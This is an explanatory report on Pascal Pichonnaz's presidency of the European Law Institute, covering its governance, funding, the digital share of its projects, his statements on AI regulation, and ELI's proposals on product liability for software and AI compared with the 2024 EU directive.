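# Pascal Pichonnaz's presidency of the European Law Institute and its work on digital law

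## The institute, Pichonnaz's presidency and the digital share of its projects

The European Law Institute (ELI) is a private association of lawyers, with its secretariat in Vienna, that drafts proposals for improving the law in Europe. Its members write model rules (provisions drafted like a statute, which bind nobody until a legislature adopts them), principles, checklists for practitioners and comments on draft EU laws, and try to get legislators and courts to use them. Pascal Pichonnaz, a Swiss professor of contract law and Roman law, was its President from September 2021 to September 2025. During his presidency, the EU adopted the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, and replaced its 1985 directive on liability for defective products. ELI had its own proposals on liability and automated decisions. How much Pichonnaz was responsible for this work depends on how ELI makes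 decisions.

### Who belongs to ELI

ELI became an international non-profit association under Belgian law on 1 June 2011, according to the European Law Institute's *About ELI*. Its founders, 52 individuals and four institutions, modelled it on the American Law Institute (ALI), founded in 1923. The University of Vienna has hosted the secretariat since 2011.

The European Law Institute (ELI) had 1,695 individual and 162 institutional members by 2024, according to its *ELI Activity Report 2024* (2024). The institutions include the European Parliament, the Court of Justice of the European Union, several supreme courts, law firms and the consumer organisation BEUC. Members are either Fellows or Observers, according to ELI's *Activity Report 2019* (2019). Fellows undertake to act on their own convictions, without regard to the interests of clients or stakeholders, and can vote. Observers cannot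 give that undertaking and have no vote. In 2024, all but 93 of the individual members were Fellows, while 99 of the 162 institutions were Observers.

The members elect a Council of up to 56 people. The Council elects an Executive Committee of seven: the President, two Vice-Presidents, the Treasurer and three others. Ten more Council seats go to the four officers and to the presidents of six European professional bodies, including those for the bars and the notaries.

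### From a proposal to a text in ELI's name

The *ELI Project Guidelines* (2024) set out the current procedure. ELI revised them twice under Pichonnaz, in December 2022 and October 2024, but their main filter predates his presidency. In February 2020 Christiane Wendehorst, then President, told the Council that projects with excellent people and topics had still failed to produce an "operative part", meaning the rules themselves. The *Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2020) record the remedy, a feasibility study of up to a year. ELI would decide whether to continue a project only after seeing a sample of its rules.

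A topic now starts with the Executive Committee, which draws on its own ideas and others' suggestions. It also looks for Reporters, the lawyers who will lead the project and draft its text. The guidelines list four tests: whether the text would make a material difference to people in Europe, whether the issue is so central that ELI ought to address it, whether the contribution would be new, and whether it could become a standard reference. A project should generally pass three. The prospective Reporters then submit a proposal and a feasibility study, with an outline of the whole text and some sample provisions. The Executive Committee may ask for changes before it sends a mature version to the Council, which can adopt the project, return it or refuse it.

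An Advisory Committee of senior experts, who need not be ELI members, comments on the drafts. Two or three of its members are Council members who serve as Assessors. They review the quality of the work and write a separate report when the text comes up for approval. A Members Consultative Committee is open to every individual member. The Reporters must submit a written report and their current draft at least twice a year, and the Council can stop a project as a last resort.

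Approval normally takes several months and three drafts. Project members and advisers review the first complete draft provision by provision. The Reporters revise it, the committees evaluate the new version, the Council comments, and the Reporters revise again. The Council then approves the text (with agreed changes if necessary), sends it back or rejects it. Finally, the Fellows have at least three weeks to vote, and can only accept or reject the text as a whole.

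Projects that aim at Council approval within a year can follow an accelerated procedure, in which the Council's vote is enough and the text does not go to the Fellows. Under the guidelines, ELI may also act outside projects when it wants to react quickly. Its Innovation Papers (short papers on a new legal question) and consultation responses (replies to European Commission consultations on questions or draft laws) are not on the project lists. Several of ELI's texts on liability and automated decisions took one of these two forms.

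### What the President decides

The rules on selecting, adopting and approving projects give the President no separate vote or veto. Pichonnaz held one of seven seats on the Executive Committee and one of 65 on the 2024 Council. The Executive Committee seat mattered more, because that committee chooses what to propose and can return a final draft to the Reporters before the Council sees it. The President also chairs the Council and represents ELI to other organisations.

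The Reporters draft the text, and ELI publishes it as editor and names them as authors. ELI does not pay them for the work, and nobody joins their team without their consent unless the Council intervenes in a failing project. The Scientific Director monitors progress and advises on drafts for the Executive Committee, and so sees the drafts more closely than any other officer. Wendehorst, Pichonnaz's predecessor as President, took the post in 2021 and still held it when the Council met in December 2025, so she has filled it throughout his presidency. According to ELI's *2022 Activity Report* (2022), she also helps to find future topics.

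Pichonnaz has been a professor at the University of Fribourg since 2000, and he chaired the Swiss Federal Commission for Consumers when ELI elected him. He was ELI's Second Vice-President by 2019. The Council elected him President on 11 February 2021, according to *ELI Council Elects Next ELI President, Vice-Presidents and Treasurer* (2021). Wendehorst was in her second consecutive term and could not stand again under ELI's statute. Pichonnaz took office that September for two years, won re-election in February 2023 and began his second term that September. On 4 March 2025, the Council unanimously chose Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell to succeed him, according to ELI's *2025 Elections Brochure* (2025). She is a professor of commercial law in Madrid and had sat on his Executive Committee. She took over on 23 September 2025, according to Wikiwand's *European Law Institute*.

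### Counting the digital projects

ELI groups its projects under three headings, one of which is "Law and Governance for the Digital Age". The scheme predates Pichonnaz's presidency; Wendehorst presented it to the Council on 21 February 2020 as a proposal of the Executive Committee, on which Pichonnaz then sat as a Vice-President. The other two headings were "Rule of Law in the 21st Century" and "Sustainable Life and Society". ELI has since reworded both, but not the digital one. Pichonnaz continued to use the scheme as president. In ELI's *ELI 2022 Annual Conference Brochure* (2022), he announced sustainability as that year's theme and promised room for the "two other research umbrellas".

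The reports for 2023 and 2024 group the projects by heading, so the digital ones are easy to count. The lists for 2019 to 2022 have no headings, so a fair rule for those years is to count a project as clearly digital if its main subject is data, software, an online service or a digital asset. Two projects are borderline. One dealt with electronic evidence in criminal proceedings but also covered traditional evidence. The other, on workers' right to disconnect, is as much about working time as about devices.

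| List | President | Current projects | Clearly digital | With borderline projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Wendehorst | 9 | 4 (44%) | 4 (44%) |
| 2020 | Wendehorst | 9 | 4 (44%) | 5 (56%) |
| 2021 | Wendehorst, then Pichonnaz | 10 | 3 (30%) | 4 (40%) |
| 2022 | Pichonnaz | 12 | 2 (17%) | 4 (33%) |
| 2023 | Pichonnaz | 14 | 4 (29%) | 4 (29%) |
| 2024 | Pichonnaz | 12 | 5 (42%) | 5 (42%) |
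| July 2026 | Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell | 12 | 4 (33%) | 4 (33%) |

The figures for 2020 and 2021 include new projects and leave out completed ones. For September 2025, the month Pichonnaz left, the University of Vienna's *ELI Annual Conference 2025* (2025) gives a total of fourteen projects and highlights five, one of them digital, which is too little information to calculate the digital share. The next full list is ELI's *Current Projects*, as it stood in July 2026.

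On these numbers, digital work was a large and steady part of ELI's programme, but it did not grow under Pichonnaz. Its share fell during his first full year and by 2024 had returned to roughly its level at the end of Wendehorst's presidency. In 2023 there were seven projects under the rule-of-law heading and four under the digital heading. In 2024 the digital heading was the largest, with five of the twelve projects.

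A list of current projects misses any that began and ended within the year, which matters for 2022. ELI completed six projects that year, four of them on digital matters: principles on blockchain and smart contracts, principles on using digital assets as security for a loan, model rules on algorithms in public administration, and a draft of a revised Product Liability Directive, the EU law on harm from defective products. ELI's digital output therefore peaked in the year when its list of current digital projects was shortest. Of the four, only the liability draft began in 2022. Work on blockchain had started in September 2018, on digital assets in March 2019 and on public administration in May 2020, all under Wendehorst. During her presidency, ELI also produced model rules on online platforms, which members approved in early 2020, and did most of the work on the Principles for a Data Economy,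 a joint project with the ALI.

Two of the inherited projects had run into difficulties. At the February 2020 meeting, Council members complained that the blockchain team was making slow progress and had not settled its method, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell questioned the project's objective. On the draft on access to digital assets, Pichonnaz pointed out that a restatement of existing law would need an analysis of the legal systems concerned, and Wendehorst worried about overlap with the data principles. ELI's *Activity Report 2020* (2020) still gave September 2021 as the end date for the digital assets project.

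The work went on much longer and was done in parts. The principles on security appeared in 2022, followed by a text on enforcing claims against digital assets, which offers guidance to courts, legislators and enforcement agents. The Council approved this text in March 2025 and the members approved it in May, six years after the project began. UIHJ's *ELI Principles and Guidance for Enforcement Against Digital Assets* (2025), a notice from the international union of judicial officers, names Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Jos Uitdehaag, the union's first vice-president, as the drafters, with earlier contributions from Sjef van Erp. ELI's reports for 2022 and 2023 both list the blockchain principles as completed, so adding up the yearly totals would count them twice.

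The digital projects first listed during Pichonnaz's presidency cover algorithmic contracts (2022), the digitalisation of civil justice and the inheritance of digital assets and data (both 2023), and co-generated data, which several parties help to produce (2024). ELI's events covered a similar mix of topics. Its first online Members' Day in 2023 dealt with law in the metaverse, and the second with the future of money, including digital currencies. The 2024 conference in Dublin was on digitalisation and fundamental rights.

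### What ELI plans now

Two of the four digital projects on the July 2026 list are new since the 2024 report. One, with the ALI, concerns the governance of biometrics. The other, with UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, will produce model contract terms for automated contracting and digital assistants.

ELI's *Prospective Projects* names eighteen further ideas, none of which is yet a current project. Nine stand under the digital heading:

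- AI and data protection
- a guide to using AI in courts and for judicial decisions
- digital justice systems that work across borders
- real estate and tokenisation, the use of digital tokens to stand for assets
- openness of court decisions in a digital age
- fundamental rights frameworks in the light of new technology
- data, AI systems and digital assets in insolvency
- model terms for contracts to provide AI
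- design requirements for trustworthy digital assistants that make contracts

Digital matters also appear under the other headings, for example in a joint project on governance and digital challenges in global value chains with UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute for the unification of private law. UNIDROIT's *ELI project proposal in the area of technology and global value chains* (2024) shows that ELI had proposed a project on this subject by April 2024, so at least this idea dates from Pichonnaz's term. If half of the planned projects really are digital, ELI is focusing more on technology after his presidency than it did during it. Many of these ideas may never become projects, though. In 2022, ELI had some twenty prospective projects and expected only some to survive scrutiny.

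### Money, independence and legitimacy

ELI's income in 2024 was €709,800. The University of Vienna gave €300,000, the European Commission gave an operating grant of €210,000, and members paid €160,100 in fees. About €39,700 came from other sources. On these amounts, the university supplied 42% of the total and the Commission just under 30%. The 2024 report gives lower percentages for both, which would fit a total nearer €770,000.

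One objection to ELI is that its members draft laws for everybody although no electorate chose them. ELI's *2023 Activity Report* (2023) puts the share of academics among members at 59%, against 26% for practising lawyers and 7% for judges and judicial officials. ELI also comments on proposals from the European Commission, which provides part of its funding. ELI could not count on that money. In September 2020 its Treasurer showed the Council two budgets for the following year, one with the Commission's grant and one without.

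To protect its independence, ELI has guidelines that allow outside funding only if the funder sets no condition on the results, and that apply conflict-of-interest rules to everyone who works on a project. The *ELI Membership Brochure* bases ELI's claim to legitimacy on internal democracy: the members run the institute, their elected Council admits projects, and the Council or the membership votes on the results.

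The funding rule is a reasonable answer to the charge that the Commission might buy a conclusion, but it does less to keep funding from influencing the choice of topics. An institute that depends on a grant has reason to choose subjects its funder is already working on, and ELI's selection tests favour topical issues anyway. The votes make Reporters answerable to other lawyers, which improves the drafting but gives nobody a public mandate. They also depend on turnout, and in February 2020 Wendehorst had to urge Council members to vote on the platform rules because ELI's texts needed "a fair number of votes". ELI's better defence may be that its texts bind no one until a legislature has debated and adopted them, although this protects the public less if officials take over a draft without much debate.

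ELI also describes its works as politically neutral, and its Council has disagreed about what that requires. At the same 2020 meeting, several members wanted ELI to speak out on threats to the rule of law in particular countries, while Wendehorst doubted that its structures and procedures were suited to political statements. In 2022, with Pichonnaz as President, the Council passed a resolution on Ukraine.

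## Pichonnaz's statements on law and technology, and his dealings with EU institutions

Pichonnaz often spoke about law and technology while he held office at ELI, but few of his own words on the subject are in print. ELI's news items paraphrase him in a few sentences. His signed texts are mainly prefaces and year-end messages to members, which cover ELI's whole programme and mention technology only briefly. The most specific quotations come from an interview with an Irish technology news site in October 2024. These sources give a fair idea of his general attitude, but not a detailed position on how to regulate technology.

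### A talk on AI and existing law, 2020

On 6 November 2020 Pichonnaz, then Second Vice-President, spoke at a webinar on addressing the challenges of AI within the current legal framework. He called his talk "Between technological understanding and legal mastery" and added a warning in the title against throwing out the baby with the bath water. According to ELI's *ELI Second Vice-President at the Tech Law Clinics Webinar* (2020), he argued that technology is useful to lawyers who understand it and incorporate it properly into their work, but cannot replace mastery of the law. Marc Clément, who was working on ELI's project on AI in public administration, drew the same conclusions.

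The proverb in the title referred to the risk that lawyers drafting rules for a new technology might be tempted to start from nothing, and so lose rules that still work. Pichonnaz cited the Principles for a Data Economy, ELI's joint project with the ALI, as an example of how to avoid this. In his view, the drafters had understood how data processing works and built on principles from other areas of law, so lawyers could recognise and use the result.

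The Principles were unfinished when he praised them, and ELI's Council approved them only in 2021. They were other people's work, with Neil B Cohen as Reporter for the American side and Wendehorst for the European side.

### The Principles for a Data Economy

Data fit badly into the law of property and sale. Many people can copy and use the same data at once, and the person who holds them is often not the person whose activity produced them. The Principles address this without making anyone the owner. One part contains rules for contracts under which a party supplies data to another or handles data on another's behalf. Another covers data rights, which a person can have against whoever controls the data even without a contract.

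The most important of these rights concern co-generated data. Suppose a farmer's tractor records soil moisture and engine performance and sends the readings to the manufacturer. The manufacturer controls the data, but the farmer helped to produce them. To decide whether and how far a party co-generated data, the Principles look at four factors, in this order of priority:

- whether the information is about that party, or about something it owns or operates
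- whether the party's activity, or its use of a product or service, produced the data
- whether the party collected or assembled the data in a way that created something new
- whether the party developed the software or another relevant component that generated the data

The farmer has a strong claim on the first two factors. The company that made the tractor's sensors can rely on the last.

Under the Principles, a party that helped produce data does not automatically have a right over them. Whether it does also depends on the size of its contribution, its reasons for the request, the legitimate interests of the controller and of third parties, any imbalance in bargaining power, and the public interest. The party may obtain access to the data, require the controller to stop using them in a certain way, or have them corrected. In exceptional cases, it may also receive a share of the profits.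 Among other conditions, the profits must be unusually high and the party must have been unable to bargain effectively for payment at the time.

This fits what Pichonnaz said about method, since contract types and the weighing of interests are familiar to any private lawyer. The drawback is that a farmer who wants the readings cannot be sure how a court would weigh so many factors, and may not think a lawsuit worth the trouble.

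### How far the Data Act agrees

The European Commission consulted the public on a planned Data Act from June to early September 2021. It asked, among other things, who should have rights in data from connected devices, which is also a central subject of the Principles. ELI responded, and Pichonnaz listed the response among the year's achievements in his first year-end message as President, in ELI's *Newsletter* (2021). Given the consultation dates, however, the response dates from the last months of Wendehorst's presidency. The Commission published its proposal in February 2022, and ELI held a public webinar on it that May. The EU adopted the Data Act in December 2023, and most of it has applied since 12 September 2025.

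Under the Act as adopted, the user of a connected product can obtain the data generated by its use and have that data passed to a third party, such as an independent repairer. The user may be the product's owner or someone who rents or leases it. The manufacturer may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user. The Act also protects businesses against unfair terms on data that another business has imposed.

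Under both the Act and the Principles, technical control over data should not settle who may use them, and a person whose activity produced the data has a claim. Under the Principles, anyone who helped generate the data may have a claim, including a supplier that needs performance data to improve its component. The Act gives the right of access to the user, so the supplier has to obtain the data through the user or by contract. It also gives contributors no general claim to a share of profits. The farmer in the example is better off under the Act, however, because a user can get the data without giving a reason or first having their interests weighed against those of others, subject to safeguards for trade secrets.

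This agreement is weak evidence that ELI influenced the Act. The Commission had already raised usage rights in co-generated industrial data in its data strategy of February 2020, more than a year before ELI approved the Principles. Drafts of the Principles existed by then, so either body could have influenced the other. Only a comparison of successive drafts, or a statement from the officials who wrote the Act, could settle the question.

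ELI and the ALI continued to promote the Principles after the Act had taken shape. On 5 December 2023, Pichonnaz and the ALI's President, David F Levi, opened a joint webinar to mark the printed edition. According to ELI's *Newsletter* (2023), representatives of the Commission, UNCITRAL, American Express and the Global Partnership on AI praised the Principles for their effect on international discussions and their adaptability to different legal systems. Praise at a launch event is weak evidence that the Principles are used, but it does show that the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that brings together governments and experts, took an interest in them. In 2024 ELI listed a project on co-generated data, the central concept of the Principles, with the partnership.

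### Messages to members, and other occasions up to 2023

Pichonnaz's 2021 message mostly lists completed work, including the data principles, the text on using digital assets as security, and ELI's responses to the Commission on data and on civil liability. He gave an opinion on only one digital matter, ELI's Innovation Papers. The first, on product liability, had been published, and the second, on algorithmic decisions, was nearly ready. He said this demonstrated "ELI's capacity to respond promptly to legal issues".

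Two years later, in his retrospective on 2023, he gave more attention to what happens to ELI's texts after publication. ELI had started holding High Level Fora, invitation-only meetings where it presents a finished text to officials, ministries and supreme courts. It held three that year, the first on blockchain and consumer protection, and more than 120 people took part. Pichonnaz wrote that the meetings brought ELI's work to the "direct attention of lawmakers", but he named no law that had changed as a result.

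The newsletter for the last two months of 2023 also briefly records several appearances by Pichonnaz. On 17 November he spoke to a course for judges about ELI's focus on digital law. On 1 December he gave a keynote on how European digital contract law shapes national legal systems, at the twentieth anniversary of the European Legal Studies Institute. On 18 December he met Armenak Utudjian, president of the Austrian bar, to discuss the effect of AI on lawyers' daily work, and discussed the digitalisation of courts with Pierpaolo Gori, a judge of the Italian Supreme Court. ELI also appeared that month in a series of interviews by Dalloz, the French legal publisher, but its notice named no interviewee, so the feature cannot be treated as a statement by Pichonnaz.

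### Soft law and legislation: the Swiss round table of November 2023

Pichonnaz gave his clearest view on how to regulate technology at a round table on "digital-friendly legislation" in Bern, Switzerland, on 20 November 2023. The justice minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, the Federal Chancellor, Walter Thurnherr, and the director of the Federal Office of Justice hosted it. ELI's *ELI President Joins Advisory Board Digital Switzerland Strategy for 2023* (2023) reports that he called for a flexible framework that might combine non-binding soft-law principles with legislation when needed. He also stressed safety, security and trust, and wanted people to remain at the centre of digital interactions.

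ELI presented him as its President and as a member of the advisory board for the Digital Switzerland Strategy, the government's plan for digital policy. He also still chaired the Swiss consumer commission that year, so it is hard to say which body, if any, he was speaking for. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Committee*, the board meets several times a year in different configurations, chaired by a minister or the Federal Chancellor, and complements a government committee on digitalisation. His seat on it should not be overrated, because the board's role is advisory and the only meeting at which ELI records his presence is the one in Bern.

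Pichonnaz favours flexible principles, but ELI's account of the meeting contains no test for when principles are enough and when a legislature should step in. Soft law is quick to revise, but a company can ignore a principle it finds inconvenient. ELI also has an institutional interest in the question, because principles are one of its main products. Pichonnaz may still be right, but his case would be stronger with a reason why principles suit, for example, smart contracts better than facial recognition.

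### The Dublin conference of October 2024

ELI held its 2024 annual conference in Dublin from 9 to 11 October. In a statement quoted in Irish Legal News' *Dublin hosts European Law Institute annual conference for first time*, Pichonnaz said ELI had chosen the city because many leading technology firms have their European headquarters there. He called it an ideal setting for discussions about AI regulation and privacy. In the *ELI Newsletter* for July and August 2024, the chairs of ELI's Irish group had already given the same reason for the conference's digital agenda.

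Two of the five main panels covered digital subjects, one on the digitalisation of civil courts and the other on AI and automated decisions. The keynote session was on AI and human rights. ELI also held its first "industry event", on AI and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with speakers from OpenAI, the Irish media regulator and the European Data Protection Board. The Irish organisers hoped it would raise ELI's local profile and cover a small part of the conference's costs. Pichonnaz took part in the industry event and the keynote session, but the panel he chaired was on family and succession law.

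The Irish Times' *Consequences of making AI central to legal decision making terrifying* (2024) reports the keynote session at length without quoting Pichonnaz. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, called the prospect of AI replacing humans at the centre of judicial decisions "frankly terrifying". He considered the AI Act good as far as it went, but saw gaps concerning the private, security and defence sectors. Ireland's Attorney General, Rossa Fanning, accepted that AI could help compile data and find documents. He objected to computers working out sentences from thousands of past cases, because people expect a person to hear their story. Marko Bošnjak, President of the European Court of Human Rights, expected the court to apply the European Convention to AI even though the Convention does not mention it.

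In Silicon Republic's *What's the debate around the efficacy of the AI Act?* (2024), published just after the conference, Pichonnaz described the AI Act as "flexible enough potentially to adapt to new risks". His view has some support, because the Commission can add uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems without a new law. However, it can add them only within the broad areas the Act already lists, such as employment and education, so a risk in a wholly new area would need new legislation.

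Pichonnaz was more cautious about enforcement. He saw it as an open question whether the authorities could make sure that developers assess risks properly, so that higher-risk algorithms receive the scrutiny they need. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had gone further earlier that year, arguing that the Act relies too much on companies' self-assessments. Pichonnaz seemed to accept the Act's design, which Shrishak was criticising, but to doubt whether the authorities would carry it out.

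On privacy, he said that nobody can be sure whether a model that learns from unstructured data is using personal data. He noted that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern individuals, and thought that courts would have to decide how those rules apply to AI that processes groups of people. He also saw no reason why Europeans should be better protected in practice than others against crime that uses AI. Silicon Republic amended the article the next day to make clear that he had not called the AI Act "soft law". Read with his remarks in Bern, the corrected interview shows that he wanted adaptable rules but did not treat a binding regulation as optional.

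His closing speech addressed cross-border legal problems and the effect of technologies such as AI on the legal profession, according to UIHJ (2024). On the first day, the Council had voted unanimously to adopt the joint project with the ALI on biometrics, so this project, which is on ELI's 2026 list, dates from his presidency. In March 2025 he returned to the theme of his 2020 talk in a debate on generative AI in legal practice.

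### His view of what a law-reform body should do

Some phrases in his texts are ELI's standard language. The brochure *2024 ELI Annual Conference and Meetings* (2024) describes ELI as "The Voice of the European Legal Community" and its subject as the law "not as it is, but as it should be". In his preface to the brochure, Pichonnaz also calls ELI the voice of the legal community, and he lists digital governance among several central issues. His Second Vice-President, Sir Geoffrey Vos, wrote more specifically about technology in the same brochure, in a paragraph on AI, fundamental rights and the slow digitalisation of courts. In his preface to ELI's activity report for 2024, Pichonnaz names algorithmic contracting as a new challenge, which was already the subject of an ELI project.

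In essence, Pichonnaz argues that a body like ELI should learn how a technology works before drafting anything, keep the existing law that still fits, react quickly, and then take the finished text directly to lawmakers. This is a reasonable way to run a law-reform institute, and it matches what ELI did under him. It gives little guidance on which uses of technology the law should forbid or who should bear the risks.

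### Contacts with the Commission and the Parliament

On 11 July 2023 Pichonnaz and ELI's Secretary General, Vanessa Wilcox, met a deputy director-general of the Commission's justice department. ELI's *ELI President Meets Deputy DG of Digital Transformation, Justice and Consumers* (2023) gives the purpose as exploring "synergies" and future cooperation. The notice mentions no digital proposal, although the official's title includes digital transformation. The only other Commission participant worked on criminal procedure, so ELI's draft directive on evidence in criminal cases may have come up, but this is a guess. The meeting shows that ELI had access to senior Commission staff, but it is not evidence that they changed anything as a result.

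At ELI's High Level Forum on workers' right to disconnect, on 18 December 2023, a Commission official came closer to acknowledging ELI's influence. Pichonnaz opened the meeting with Stefan Olsson, a deputy director-general in the employment department. Olsson said that the Commission "always values the work of ELI" and that its ten principles would be very important in the department's future work on the subject. His remarks were polite but promised little more than that the department would read the principles.

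ELI communicates with the Commission more regularly through written consultations, in which Pichonnaz played a small part. In November 2024 the Commission asked for views on how to define an AI system and how to apply the AI Act's prohibitions. Wendehorst and the computer scientist Bernhard Nessler drafted ELI's answer. ELI thanks Pichonnaz, among several others, in *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation*.

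The European Parliament is a member of ELI, and its President, Roberta Metsola, wrote the cover letter for the May and June issue of ELI's *Newsletter* (2022) at the invitation of Pichonnaz and Wilcox. She called ELI "an invaluable organisation" that the Parliament could rely on in matters of justice, and praised the ELI Council's resolution on Ukraine. She wrote about the rule of law and did not mention AI or data. The same issue announced ELI's new paper on automated decisions and its webinar on the Data Act, both directly relevant to laws that the Parliament would have to vote on.

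## Liability for defective software and AI

ELI published four texts on product liability between January 2021 and January 2023, and Pichonnaz was on the team behind three of them. The texts dealt with the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for damage caused by defective products even when they were not at fault. The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

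### Why the 1985 directive fitted software badly

The directive covers movable things and electricity. If a washing machine floods a kitchen because its built-in software fails, the machine is defective and its producer is liable. It was much less clear whether a separately downloaded app is a product, or whether the victim could sue the company that wrote the machine's software.

Updates did not fit the directive any better. A producer escapes liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product into circulation. This works for a toaster, which is finished when it leaves the factory. But the maker of a connected device can change how it works years after the sale, and under the old wording could argue that it was not liable for a flaw introduced by a later update.

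How hard it is to prove a defect depends on the product. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022), in *European Commission's Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, point out that a victim need not show which part of a single device failed, only that the device as a whole was unsafe. Proof is harder for systems such as a smart home, where devices and programs from several companies work together and depend on outside data. With AI it may also be unclear what safe performance would look like, since few people know what to expect of an algorithm in the way they know that a lawn mower should not injure its user.

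### The Innovation Paper of 2021 and the response of 2022

ELI chose this subject for its first Innovation Paper, *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age*. Christian Twigg-Flesner, a professor at the University of Warwick, wrote it in consultation with ELI members. The Council approved it on 21 January 2021, according to ELI's *Council Decision CD 2021/1* (2021), eight months before Pichonnaz became President.

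Twigg-Flesner wanted the directive to cover purely digital products as well as devices that contain software, and to treat the loss of data as damage. He also took up an idea from a 2019 report by the European Commission's expert group on new technologies. If several products form a "commercial and technological unit", for instance because companies market them together or they depend on each other technically, the victim would have to prove only that the unit was defective. Every company that contributed to the unit could then be liable.

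In autumn 2021 the Commission consulted the public on liability and AI. ELI's response, due by 10 January 2022, lists Pichonnaz as one of seven authors, as does the journal version, *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*. This is the most direct evidence in the four texts of his position on AI liability, but the position is a joint one. Bernhard A Koch, a professor in Innsbruck, led the group, and the text does not show who wrote which part.

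The seven authors endorsed most of the Innovation Paper and went further on several points. They wanted the directive to cover subscription software used over the internet, since a defect harms the victim just as much when the program runs on a remote server. They also wanted to abolish the rule that extinguishes every claim ten years after the product went into circulation. They would have excluded raw data, such as the maps in a navigation system, from the directive.

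### AI and the duty of care

Koch and colleagues expected even a reformed directive to leave gaps for AI, because it covers only some kinds of harm and some defendants. They did not think a single rule could fill those gaps. They considered strict liability, which requires no fault, appropriate only for inherently dangerous uses, and thought a "high-risk" label under the AI Act would not normally be enough.

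For other uses, they suggested that courts presume the person responsible for the AI system had breached a duty of care, unless that person proved having done everything reasonable in light of current knowledge. They compared this with the liability of animal keepers. Under article 56 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, a keeper is liable for harm the animal does unless the keeper proves due care or proves that the harm would have happened anyway. They saw the same difficulty with AI as with an animal, which can behave unpredictably and whose bite an outsider can rarely trace to a mistake in its training.

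The comparison explains well why the victim should not have to prove a specific mistake, but it is less helpful in deciding who should pay. A dog usually has one keeper, while one company may develop an AI system, another may supply its data and a third may use it on customers. The authors write mainly about designers and producers, but the company using the system may be the one that skipped the checks. They also warn that shifting the burden of proof often decides the case, and would apply the presumption only where proving a breach is disproportionately difficult and costly.

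They supported a further rule for companies that replace staff with AI. If a company would be liable for a human assistant's error, it should be liable to the same extent when it uses AI for the task. The AI would be judged by the standard of a human assistant until the technology becomes better at preventing harm, and then by the standard of comparable technology.

For a 2024 conference in Fribourg, Pichonnaz wrote a paper on AI and the duty of care in Swiss civil liability. The conference volume appeared in 2026. Switzerland is outside the EU, so the new directive does not apply there. A Swiss victim who cannot rely on product liability or another special rule generally has to prove fault, which the response described as unrealistic for some uses of AI.

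### ELI's draft of a new directive

Wendehorst had written a tentative full directive while the group was preparing its response, but the group had no time to discuss it before the deadline. It met again in spring 2022 to develop her text. The *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022) lists her as project chair, Koch and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti as Reporters, and Pichonnaz as one of four other team members. The Council approved the draft on 5 July 2022.

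ELI's leadership was unusually involved in this project. Its President and Scientific Director were on the team, and its Treasurer, Pietro Sirena, was one of the three Assessors who reviewed the work. The advisers included representatives of consumers, injury lawyers and insurers, which is some reassurance, but they had little time because the project moved quickly.

The most original part of the draft is a chapter on companies that break product safety law. A victim could claim if the company breached a safety duty, one specific purpose of that duty was to prevent this kind of harm, and the breach increased a risk that then materialised. The company could avoid liability by proving that it had complied, that compliance would have made no difference, or that an obstacle beyond its control prevented it from complying. Unlike the rest of the draft, this chapter also covers purely financial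 loss.

ELI later illustrated the idea with software that scores applicants for credit. In the example, the software wrongly rejects an unusual number of creditworthy people, and 30% of the bank employees who should correct it do not understand its limitations. If the producer knows this and does not take the corrective action that the AI Act would require, a rejected customer could claim for the financial loss. The customer would still have to prove causation, which may be difficult if the bank had other reasons to refuse.

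The Commission published its own proposal on 28 September 2022. Pichonnaz was again on the team for ELI's reply, *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023), which the ELI Council approved on 1 December 2022. ELI welcomed the proposal as "a solid foundation" but asked for many changes. The table compares ELI's draft with the Commission's proposal and the directive adopted in 2024, using the Council of the European Union's text of the directive.

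| | ELI's draft, July 2022 | Commission's proposal, September 2022 | Directive of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Covers digital content and digital services, alone or in a device | Names software as a product; unclear on subscription software | Names software as a product; a recital includes subscription software |
| Updates | Producer answers for updates it authorised and for missing updates that safety law requires | Manufacturer answers for updates, and for missing safety updates, within its control | Same approach; control includes the ability to supply updates |
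| Online platforms | Liable if they appear to be the seller and no EU importer or representative can be found | Liable if they appear to be the seller and do not identify a responsible business or their supplier within a month | Same approach as the proposal |
| Disclosure | No general duty; the burden of proof shifts if logs required by law are missing or withheld | Court can order the defendant to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible | Same, and the defendant can also request evidence from the claimant |
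| Burden of proof | On the victim, but states must keep it from being too onerous; it shifts after certain breaches of safety rules | On the victim, with presumptions, for example after an obvious malfunction | Same approach, with a simpler test for technically complex cases |
| Damage to data | Covers damage to private and business files, and data leaks | Covers loss or corruption, unless the data are used only for work | Covers destruction or corruption of data not used for work; leaks excluded |
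| Defect nobody could have discovered | Defence kept, but judged at the latest authorised update | Defence kept and extended to the period of the manufacturer's control; states lose their right to exclude it | Defence kept; states can exclude it under certain conditions |

The 2024 directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially (IAPP, *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, 2024).

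### Did ELI influence the directive?

Several changes between the proposal and the final text match ELI's requests. ELI wanted the directive to state clearly that subscription software is a product, and a recital now does so. It considered 15 years too short a limit for injuries that are slow to appear, and the limit is now 25 years. It called the test for technically complex cases unclear, and the legislators simplified it. The proposal had also removed the states' right to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, which ELI called inexplicable, and the legislators restored that right with conditions.

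The directive departs from ELI's proposals on other points. It does not cover data leaks or damage to business files, and it still extinguishes claims after a fixed period. The European legislator also did not take up ELI's suggestion of a chapter on breaches of safety law, as ELI's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) states.

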